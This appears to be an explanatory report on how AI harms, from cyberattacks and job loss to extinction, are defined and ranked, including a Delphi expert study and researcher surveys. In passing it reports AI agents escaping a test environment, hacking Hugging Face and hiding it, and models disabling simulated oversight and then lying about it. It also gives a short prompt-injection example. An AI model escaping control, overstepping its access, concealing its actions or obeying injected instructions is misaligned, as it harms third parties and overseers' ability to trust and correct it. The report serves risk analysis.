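# How AI Harms Are Ranked, from Security Exposure to Labour Replacement and Extinction, and How Public Warnings Present Them

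## What harms do AI warnings describe, and who issues them?

Researchers, company executives and campaigners warn the public and governments that AI may cause serious harms, ranging from computer break-ins to human extinction. In November 2026, for example, Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, wrote in an open letter to his family that AI systems had hacked several companies that year and would take almost all jobs within ten years, according to India.com's *Worse than Covid?*. He also warned of a threat to human survival, and Deccan Chronicle put his estimate in its headline, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026).

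These are different kinds of claims. The break-ins have happened, and investigators can examine them. The claim about jobs is a forecast that can be checked against employment statistics over the years. The claim about survival concerns an unprecedented event, and the number attached to it is one person's judgement. Comparing these harms requires terms that distinguish between them.

### The harms

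Security exposure is the degree to which AI-enabled attacks, insecure AI systems, or AI agents acting outside their permitted scope can harm people and organisations. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that state-associated groups and other malicious actors use AI tools in cyber operations. Attackers can also target AI systems themselves. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to forward its owner's private files.

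An agent that exceeds its scope can do harm without a human attacker. In the best-known case, from the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment to the open internet, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). About 700 agents then hacked Hugging Face, another AI firm, to complete their test, and tried to hide what they had done. The testers had deliberately removed safeguards, so the incident is better evidence of what such agents can do without them than of how released products behave.

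Two further terms describe how a harm comes about. Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using AI as a tool. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, so it does not include an agent that exceeds its scope but that engineers can still stop. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a structured consultation of experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) class a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. They class it under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, an accident or a system pursuing goals that people did not intend. They concede that the two categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

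Labour replacement is AI doing people's work, rather than assisting them, on a scale that lowers employment or wages across whole occupations. A clear example of a warning about it is the prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, reported in Financial Express' *AI to become more powerful in 10 years?* Layoffs at a single company do not amount to labour replacement, even if the company blames AI. Meta and Coinbase have cited AI while cutting staff, but some observers suspect earlier over-hiring and ordinary cost-cutting, as L.A. Times' *Economists, tech leaders warn AI could bring 'large-scale job displacement'* (2026) notes.

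Much of the confusion about jobs comes from treating job exposure as job loss. Job exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and it does not by itself imply job loss. Suppose AI can do half the work of a firm's ten bookkeeping clerks. The firm could dismiss five of them, keep all ten and serve twice as many clients, or find that checking the AI's output uses up the time saved. Job exposure is 50 per cent in every case, but job loss ranges from five posts to none. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes actual changes in employment as still emerging, while it rates the evidence of AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud as strong.

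Immediate harms are those that deployed AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, misinformation and lost work. Saeri and colleagues count deepfake fraud, in which a criminal uses a synthetic voice or face to impersonate somebody, among the harms that people suffer daily. The term "immediate" refers only to timing, so an immediate harm can also belong to another category. Deepfake fraud, for example, is also a case of security exposure. A translator who loses her clients to AI has suffered an immediate harm, whether or not labour replacement across her occupation follows. Immediate harms can still be poorly measured. Bengio and colleagues find ample documentation that people use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

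### What counts as catastrophic or existential

Catastrophic harm is very large harm short of extinction, such as an engineered epidemic that kills several million people. Researchers have not agreed on how large the harm must be. Saeri and colleagues put "catastrophic" at the top of a five-step scale and attach figures to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) use other thresholds, and they also differ on whether an existential outcome is a kind of catastrophe or something separate.

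| Work | Threshold for "catastrophic" | Place of existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | No separate step on the scale |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order | A subset of catastrophic risk |
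| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | About 10 per cent of the world's population affected, with eventual recovery | A separate category, without recovery |

A cyberattack that halts payment systems, costs $150 billion and kills nobody is a catastrophe by the first threshold in the table. By the last, it is a catastrophe only if it affects about 800 million people. Suppose an insurer, thinking of financial losses, says that AI will probably cause a catastrophe by 2030, and a biologist, who takes the word to mean the death of most of humanity, calls this absurd. The two may agree on every fact about AI and on the probability of every event, but they would discover this only if one asked the other for a numerical threshold.

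Stating a threshold helps but does not remove the difficulty. A scale that equates 1 million deaths with $100 billion implies, taken literally, a price of $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors might not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes mass unemployment that destabilises entire economies among possible catastrophes, so a warning about jobs can also be a warning of catastrophe.

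The word "existential" is also used inconsistently. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found loose usage on both sides of the debate. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" while criticising the attention they receive. Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger seriously, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Journalists do the same. The scenario in ABC News, in which runaway AI "kills millions of people or even all of humanity", covers both catastrophe and extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a glossary for this reason, with a note that other authors use "non-equivalent definitions".

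For comparing warnings, it is most useful to define existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to confine the term to extinction, because most of the present debate concerns extinction, although they note that the philosopher Toby Ord and others also include permanent collapse and irreversible dystopias. The narrower definition is tidier, but it leaves out permanent disempowerment, which many people would consider nearly as bad as extinction and which would come about differently.

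Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out the difference with some care. Extinction means that no member of the human species is left alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the course of civilisation, together with any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while people remain alive and prosperous. It need not start with a disaster. Governments and firms might hand one decision after another to AI systems until no institution remained that could take the decisions back. Delegation alone would not suffice, because people who can still replace or overrule the systems have kept their power. (They list irreversible collapse of civilisation as a further endpoint, which some humans might survive.)

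Each outcome therefore needs its own argument. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why survival, adaptation and intervention would all fail everywhere, even though human populations live far apart and in very different circumstances. Someone who predicts disempowerment has to explain why it could never be reversed. Evidence that AI can cause severe disruption doesn't establish either outcome, and Sienicki and Sienicki rightly call it support for a weaker claim.

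### The people who warn

Researchers in the AI ethics community mainly study fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. Timnit Gebru, one of its best-known members, has questioned whether worries about existential risk deserve serious attention. The AI safety community mainly studies how to keep increasingly capable systems reliable, aligned with human aims and under control. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues at length against drawing a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms, although many people define AI safety as the study of future catastrophes.

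The two communities differ measurably in the harms they put first, though some individuals share concerns with both. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety specialist at OpenAI, warns that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. She also objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article. Official documents also divide up the harms. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They describe their work as a complement to other assessments that cover these broader concerns, so the omission does not imply that those harms matter less.

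Some warnings from security researchers concern the next few years. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor thinks AI could give attackers a temporary advantage while defences adapt, according to Mediafax. Security researchers disagree about the larger dangers. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that a swarm of AI agents given vague instructions might next attack hospitals, whereas Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thinks existential risk gets more media attention than its likelihood warrants.

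Labour economists measure how technology affects employment and wages, and several also argue about what it should do. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University wants AI to complement people rather than imitate them.

Laboratory executives and staff build the systems they warn about. They have information that outsiders lack, and they have money and reputations at stake. In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were among the executives who called for slower development of the technology their companies sell. Staff may want something different from executives, and some criticise their employers in public.

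Campaign groups want governments or companies to change their approach to AI. The Center for AI Safety, which issued the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, combines research with advocacy. In July 2026 hundreds of protesters in San Francisco marched to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with signs reading "Stop the AI race". Natalie Foster's Economic Security Project is concerned instead with how automation affects workers.

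### What a warning can show about its author's beliefs

An open letter contains only what many people will agree to sign, which is often less than any of them believes. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement calls for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no mechanism, date or probability, so it can be signed by someone who expects extinction or by someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and considers that risk unacceptable. The organisers kept it short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks.

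"We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement on AI and the economy, is equally broad. The 88-word text, which Financial Express prints in full, lists both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards as possible effects of AI. More than 200 people signed it, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist known for dismissing fears of extinction. Their signatures show that both men consider the economic question urgent, but not how many jobs either expects to disappear.

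An essay has room for reasons, so readers can test the argument step by step. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, describes a sequel that makes a five-part proposal for legislation and describes steps Anthropic had taken on its own. But essayists choose which questions to answer, and a chief executive who writes about regulation is also trying to shape the rules for his own company and its rivals. Measures that a company has already taken at some sacrifice to itself are better evidence of belief than an essay's wording. A short post, such as Altman's remark on the social network X that AI could go "very badly", gives no reasons and involves no sacrifice.

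A witness giving testimony answers someone else's questions, and a false answer to a legislature can have legal consequences. A good questioner may therefore draw out a probability or a doubt that an essayist would have left out. But a witness can still reveal very little. When Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, testified before the United States Congress in late 2026, he mostly said he did not know or did not recall, according to reports relayed by thezvi.

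People who resign give up a salary and often shares in the company, so a resignation is fairly good evidence that they are sincere, though not that their beliefs are correct. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote in a thread, partly reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that those who develop AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. His resignation is evidence of his own conviction, but his account of what his colleagues believe is second-hand.

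Tenbarge (2026) notes in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. That affects how much he gave up and how much he saw there, though he says he spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Other employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then expressed similar fears. It is harder to tell how many of their colleagues agree, because people who share a fear are more likely to answer such a post than people who do not.

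## By what criteria are AI harms put in order?

Researchers who compare AI harms use at least seven criteria: when a harm arrives, how likely it is, how severely it affects each person, how many people it affects, whether it is reversible, how strong the evidence for it is, and what causes it. People who are equally sincere and well informed about AI can rank the same harms differently because they use different criteria.

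### The seven criteria

Timing, one criterion for ordering harms, has several meanings. It can mean when a harm begins, which may be this year or in thirty years, or how long it lasts, which may be a week or a century. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean whether a risk arises before or after developers deploy a system. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents took place during a test, so it would probably count as "pre-deployment", although the harm has already happened.

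Likelihood means little without a stated period, because a 10 per cent chance within five years is far more alarming than the same chance within the century. For a common harm such as fraud, an analyst can count past cases and project from them. An unprecedented harm has no past cases, so its probability has to come from models or judgement. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe the probabilities in their expert consultation as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

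A grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classifies harms separately by scope and severity. Scope ranges from a single person to all future generations, and severity for those affected ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A fatal crash of a self-driving car is crushing but personal, while a slight loss of privacy for every smartphone owner is global but barely noticeable. The crash therefore ranks higher by severity but lower by the number of people affected. A single ranking requires a rule for weighing many small losses against a few large ones, which measurement cannot supply.

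Whether a harm is reversible depends partly on who has to recover. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier waves of automation caused significant hardship for displaced workers, but that many workers' real wages rose strongly in the longer term. Society's recovery did not help a displaced worker who never found a comparable job. Extinction is irreversible for everyone and removes any chance to learn from the mistake. For this reason, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, some researchers want to prevent very large harms even when they are improbable, alongside work on current ones.

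The quality of evidence describes what people know about a harm rather than the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Ranking harms by evidence therefore places those that have already happened higher, especially if victims report them. People who lose money to a deepfake are often too embarrassed to report it.

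Grouping harms by cause helps to show who could prevent them, but it does not rank them. Police and access controls can hinder a criminal who uses AI for fraud, but they do nothing about a system that pursues the wrong goal because its developers specified the goal badly. Neither police nor engineers can do much about falling demand for translators.

### What do "near-term" and "long-term" mean?

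Writers often reduce several of these criteria to two labels, "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels merge four dimensions, each a matter of degree, on which researchers' priorities differ. "Capabilities" concerns whether a researcher studies today's AI systems or much more advanced ones. "Impacts" concerns whether the effects on society are immediate or much further ahead. "Certainty" concerns whether the issues are well understood or speculative, and "extremity" concerns whether a researcher is interested in effects of every size or prioritises the very largest.

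Their evidence is how other authors define the terms. In a 2017 guide to working in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those that society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise mainly when AI is "much more advanced than it is today". Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described long-term concerns as "less certain". Edward Parson and colleagues associated the long term with existential risks, and so with extremity. Seth Baum divided researchers into "presentists" and "futurists" according to the kind of AI they think deserves attention.

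An issue can therefore be near-term for one author and long-term for another. Biased software that decides who gets a loan uses existing technology, yet it may entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases, along with effects five to ten years away, because neither label covers them. The labels also go out of date. An AI agent that breaks into a company without being told to would have been a long-term issue by Brundage's definition in 2017, but incident investigators now deal with such cases.

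The confusion has led people to argue past one another. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI could threaten humanity with a survey showing that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not require superhuman AI to be imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was at the time.

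Clearer terms would not end every dispute. Prunkl and Whittlestone see a tension between working on harms that are certain and working on harms that may be extreme, and they suspect that it drives much of the division between the two camps. They also mention moral disagreements, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than future generations, or whether the worst-off should come first. Other disagreements concern what research can achieve. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, since nobody can work productively on a problem so remote. His position was reasonable in 2015 but is weaker now that researchers can experiment on relevant behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false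 statements about having done so.

Labour replacement is a good test of Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument, though they do not use it as an example. Chatbots already do some writing and translation, but replacing workers across most occupations would require systems that do nearly every task more cheaply than people. The effects may begin now and last for decades, because a graduate who cannot find a first job also misses the experience on which later pay depends.

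The evidence on labour replacement varies with the scope of the claim. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online labour platform that found 2 per cent fewer writing jobs and a 5.2 per cent drop in writers' monthly earnings four months after ChatGPT's release. But national studies of Denmark and the United States found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment.

The possible scale varies even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites economic modelling by Barnett (2025) that puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years at roughly 33 per cent. Wages would fall because AI labour multiplies faster than factories and infrastructure, so each additional worker, human or artificial, adds less to output and earns less. The percentage depends on that assumption about relative growth and is much weaker evidence than a count of freelance jobs.

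"Near-term" is a fair label for the lost income of freelance writers and "long-term" for wages below subsistence, but neither fits labour replacement as a whole. Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument therefore holds for labour replacement, but their own scheme misses two distinctions that matter a great deal for jobs. "Impacts" does not separate a harm that begins late from one that begins today and persists, and "extremity" does not separate a moderate loss for a billion people from a severe loss for a million.

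### Three ways to arrange the harms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, groups risks by cause rather than by date. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) The order of the chapters is not a ranking, since Bengio and colleagues warn that the categories overlap and that a risk's inclusion does not imply that it is likely or severe.

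Slattery and colleagues set out to reconcile the many existing lists of AI risks. They screened 7,945 of the 17,288 records their searches found, using machine-learning software that indicated when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. The searches and later recommendations from experts yielded 74 frameworks containing 1,725 risks. The resulting AI Risk Repository classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. It also sorts the risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which Saeri and colleagues used as the categories for their expert ratings.

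The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so two lists of "the risks of AI" may have little in common. The Repository does not show which risks matter most, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. The number of frameworks that mention a risk does not measure its importance either. For example, only 7 per cent of frameworks cover risks from interactions among several AI systems, and the agents' joint attack on Hugging Face came a few months after the article appeared in March 2026.

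*The AI Risk Spectrum* differs from both in sorting risks by severity as well as by cause. The causes it lists are misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human intentions) and systemic effects. Its severity levels range from individual and local harms to catastrophic and then existential ones. It treats competition between developers, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of coordination separately, as amplifiers of every kind of risk.

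| Arrangement | Cyberattack | Unemployment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Systemic risks, under labour market impacts | No section of its own; the nearest is loss of control, under malfunctions |
| Slattery and colleagues | Malicious actors, for attacks that use AI; privacy and security, for attacks on AI systems | Socioeconomic and environmental harm, across two subdomains | No subdomain of its own; the nearest cover weapons and mass harm, AI pursuing its own goals, and dangerous capabilities |
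| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Misuse | Systemic risks that accumulate gradually | Part of the highest level of severity, whatever the cause |

(The Repository's subdomains also have numbers, but these are an unreliable guide. Cyberattacks are 4.2 in the article and 4.3 on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*)

The first two arrangements have no heading for extinction because they sort mainly by cause or subject, and extinction is an outcome. A terrorist might release an engineered pathogen, or an AI system might pursue a goal incompatible with human survival. Either could cause extinction, but the first is misuse and the second is misalignment, and they call for different precautions. Asking whether cyberattacks or extinction are the greater danger therefore compares a method with a result. Permanent disempowerment is split differently.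 Bengio and colleagues reserve their section on loss of control for AI systems that actively undermine human control, and cover gradual over-reliance on AI partly under human autonomy.

All three arrangements in the table class cyberattacks that use AI as human wrongdoing. That fits a criminal who writes malware with a chatbot, but not the Hugging Face incident, in which no person had asked the agents to attack another company. That attack belongs with malfunctions or misalignment if harms are sorted by cause. A government that counted only the cyberattacks classed as "malicious use" would miss part of its security exposure.

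### A ranking with invented numbers

None of the three arrangements combines likelihood and severity into a single ranking. The usual way to do this is to multiply the probability of a harm by the size of the loss, which gives the expected loss. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to set priorities this way.

This example uses invented figures for three harms that might occur in the next ten years. A wave of AI-enabled fraud has a 90 per cent probability and would cost $10 billion. Mass job loss has a 30 per cent probability and would cost $1 trillion. Extinction has a 1 per cent probability and would kill all 8 billion people. For simplicity, fraud and job loss cause no deaths.

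| Harm (invented figures) | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected money lost | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud wave | 90% | $10 billion | $9 billion | 0 |
| Mass job loss | 30% | $1 trillion | $300 billion | 0 |
| Extinction | 1% | 8 billion lives | No figure without a price per life | 80 million |

Ranking by likelihood puts fraud first, job loss second and extinction third. Ranking by expected money lost puts job loss first and fraud second, with extinction last if the analyst counts only direct financial losses. Ranking by expected deaths puts extinction first, with the other two tied at zero. A security specialist, an economist and a campaigner against extinction could therefore agree on all the estimates and each rank a different harm first.

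The ranking of harms by money also depends on whether the analyst puts a price on lives. At $100,000 per life, the rate implied by the severity scale of Saeri and colleagues, extinction would cost $800 trillion. One per cent of that is $8 trillion, which moves extinction from last place to first. This change comes from a moral choice about the value of a life, not from a new fact about AI.

Ranking harms by expected deaths also involves a choice, because it treats a 1 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die as equal to the certain death of 80 million. Someone who values the existence of future generations will consider the risk of extinction much worse, since 80 million deaths would leave almost all of humanity alive to recover.

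### Can a guess multiplied by a huge loss settle anything?

Critics can object that such a calculation is not a reliable way to rank harms when the probability has little support, because the loss is so large that a small change in the guess can change the whole order. At $100,000 per life, a 1 per cent probability of extinction gives an expected cost of $8 trillion and ranks extinction first, while a 0.001 per cent probability gives $8 billion and ranks it last, just below fraud. Past cases cannot show which probability is closer to the truth. The method also favours speculative harms, since anyone can describe another way for everyone to die, give it a probability of one in a million, and claim 8,000 expected deaths.

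The reply is that refusing to multiply probability by severity still leaves a guess about the probability. A government that spends nothing on preventing extinction is acting as if the probability were negligible, and that judgement needs support too. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. Waiting is a particularly poor option for extinction, because the only conclusive evidence of its likelihood would come too late to use.

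The same calculation, run in reverse, gives the probability at which two harms change places in the ranking. In the example, extinction has a higher expected cost than mass job loss if its probability exceeds 0.0375 per cent, or about 1 in 2,700. People who could never agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it lies above or below that figure. Anyone who ranks one harm above the other then has a definite claim to defend about which side of the figure the probability falls on.

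The reply justifies taking an uncertain risk seriously and paying to learn more about it. It does not justify the ranking when the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of the threshold, or show how much to spend on prevention. Answering those questions requires better evidence about how the harm could happen. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues list among the main gaps detailed threat modelling, the step-by-step analysis of how a system might escape human control.

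## Which harms do experts rank highest, and why do they disagree?

When a harm has no past cases, researchers can ask experts how likely they think it is. The most detailed attempt to do this across many AI harms is a June 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently.

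### The Delphi study

The 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues held the rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The questions covered the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository over the five years to September 2030.

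For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level seemed. An expert who was sure the harm would be serious but unsure how serious might put 50 points on level 3, 40 on level 4 and 10 on level 5. Averaging these answers gave each risk a mean severity and a probability of catastrophe. Experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so the number who rated each risk ranges from 34 to 163.

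The five risks below had the highest mean severity in a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations continue their present practices without adding measures against AI risks.

| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems able to deceive, design weapons or copy themselves, whatever sets off the harm | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
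| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states racing to deploy AI and releasing unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to develop or use weapons, including malware | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | AI concentrating power and resources in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | AI systems inadvertently producing or spreading falsehoods | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

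The order within the table means little, because three risks tie at 3.49 and only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The intervals for the probability of catastrophe also overlap. They indicate how much an average might have differed if other experts of the same kind had answered, but they don't measure how wrong such experts might be as a group.

The headings also overlap. A race between companies might lead one of them to release a system that writes advanced malware, which a criminal then uses to shut down hospitals. That single disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

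This overlap affects how to read the study's finding that experts put the probability of catastrophe above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. If a single event caused all of them, the chance would be no higher than 21.5 per cent, the figure for the most likely risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

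The study also gives no separate probability for cyberattacks. The 21 per cent figure also covers biological and autonomous weapons, and includes state programmes as well as lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools. Security flaws in AI systems are a separate category, and unprompted break-ins by AI agents would probably fall under a third, so no single number in the study measures security exposure. The experts answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

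### How the threshold affects the ranking

The study counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. A biological weapon would probably qualify by deaths. Unemployment could qualify by financial losses alone, if experts include lost pay. American workers together earn somewhat more than $10 trillion a year, so a 1 per cent fall in their pay for one year would exceed $100 billion. That is far less than workers would lose in the mass replacement that some warnings describe.

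The low financial threshold may therefore raise the ranking of economic harms. Another bias may lower it, since Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts can picture a security catastrophe more easily than one that consists of gradual social and economic change. It is unclear which effect is larger.

In a pilot with six experts, the threshold for catastrophic losses was $10 billion, but some AI risks already caused larger losses each year and would have counted as catastrophes immediately. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but didn't change the level below it, which ends at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore falls between the two levels, and experts who expected one had to choose the higher or lower level.

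The scale counts both a loss of $100 billion and the extinction of humanity as level 5, its highest level, so the ranking cannot show which risk is most likely to kill everyone. A higher threshold might change the order and would certainly lower the probabilities. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths have produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Part of the gap is due to who answers, because specialists in a risk often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions do.

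Another weakness of mean severity is that it treats every step on the scale as equal. "Substantial" harm, level 3, means 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm, level 4, goes up to 1 million deaths or $10 billion. Moving up one level can multiply the harm by several thousand but adds only one point to the score.

This helps explain why false information reached the top five despite a much lower probability of catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks. Without the catastrophic level, the remaining points average about 3.2 for false information and 3.1 for weapons and cyberattacks. Experts were more confident that false information would do considerable damage, which almost made up for its smaller chance of a catastrophe. Multiplying probabilities by actual losses would place weapons and cyberattacks well ahead.

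### Which risks remain after precautions?

Saeri and colleagues also asked for ratings in a second scenario, where organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points to 7 per cent, and from misalignment by about 8 points to 9 per cent.

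The estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent for five risks. It was 12 per cent each for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, and 11 per cent each for power centralisation and the combined category of inequality and unemployment. It remained at least 5 per cent for every risk.

The risk of inequality and unemployment is not among the five most severe, but it is among the five that remain above 10 per cent even with precautions. One participant reasoned that inequality is deeply rooted in economic and social systems, and that automation could destroy jobs while enriching the people who own AI. If that is right, safety testing at an AI company will do little for displaced workers, who would need help from tax, education or labour policy.

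The evidence for this conclusion is modest. The risks that fell most had started high and so had the most room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues cannot separate that effect from a real belief that such risks are easier to reduce. They also described the second scenario in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined voluntary guidelines and another a licensing regime. The 10 per cent line is only a reference level for comparing the risks. The intervals in the first scenario are about 10 points wide, so the difference between 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment and 9 per cent for misalignment is too small to support a ranking. The inequality and unemployment category also combines two harms, so some experts may have been thinking of concentrated wealth and not of lost jobs.

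### Why do the same experts worry about different things?

At the end of the survey, all participants chose the three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. This produced a different order:

| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
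| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Competitive dynamics and false information have dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity.

One reason is that only specialists in a given risk rated its severity, while every participant could name it as a concern. A cybersecurity specialist who claimed no expertise in overreliance could not rate its severity, but she could still name it as a concern after watching her colleagues accept a chatbot's mistakes. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their own fields more salient. Experts may also care about things that the severity scale does not capture well.

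The ranking also depends on how the Repository categorises risks. It has separate headings for deliberate disinformation, inadvertent false information, and the loss of a shared sense of what is real, so an expert who worries about public information has to divide her votes among them. Between 22.1 and 43.7 per cent of the experts chose at least one of the two information risks in the table, depending on how many chose both. Those risks might well have ranked first under a single heading.

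No risk came close to a majority. Nearly three-quarters of the experts left the leading concern, weapons and cyberattacks, out of their top three. If experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 per cent of them, so the leading concern drew only about twice as many votes as chance would produce. These answers give little support to a headline that says experts consider one particular harm the greatest danger of AI.

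### What AI researchers expect

Participants in the Delphi study specialise in AI risks. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth in a series of surveys of a broader group, people who publish at leading AI venues on any subject. The paper is from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI.

The third survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. One version of the question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities,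 which raised the mean but hardly affected the median.

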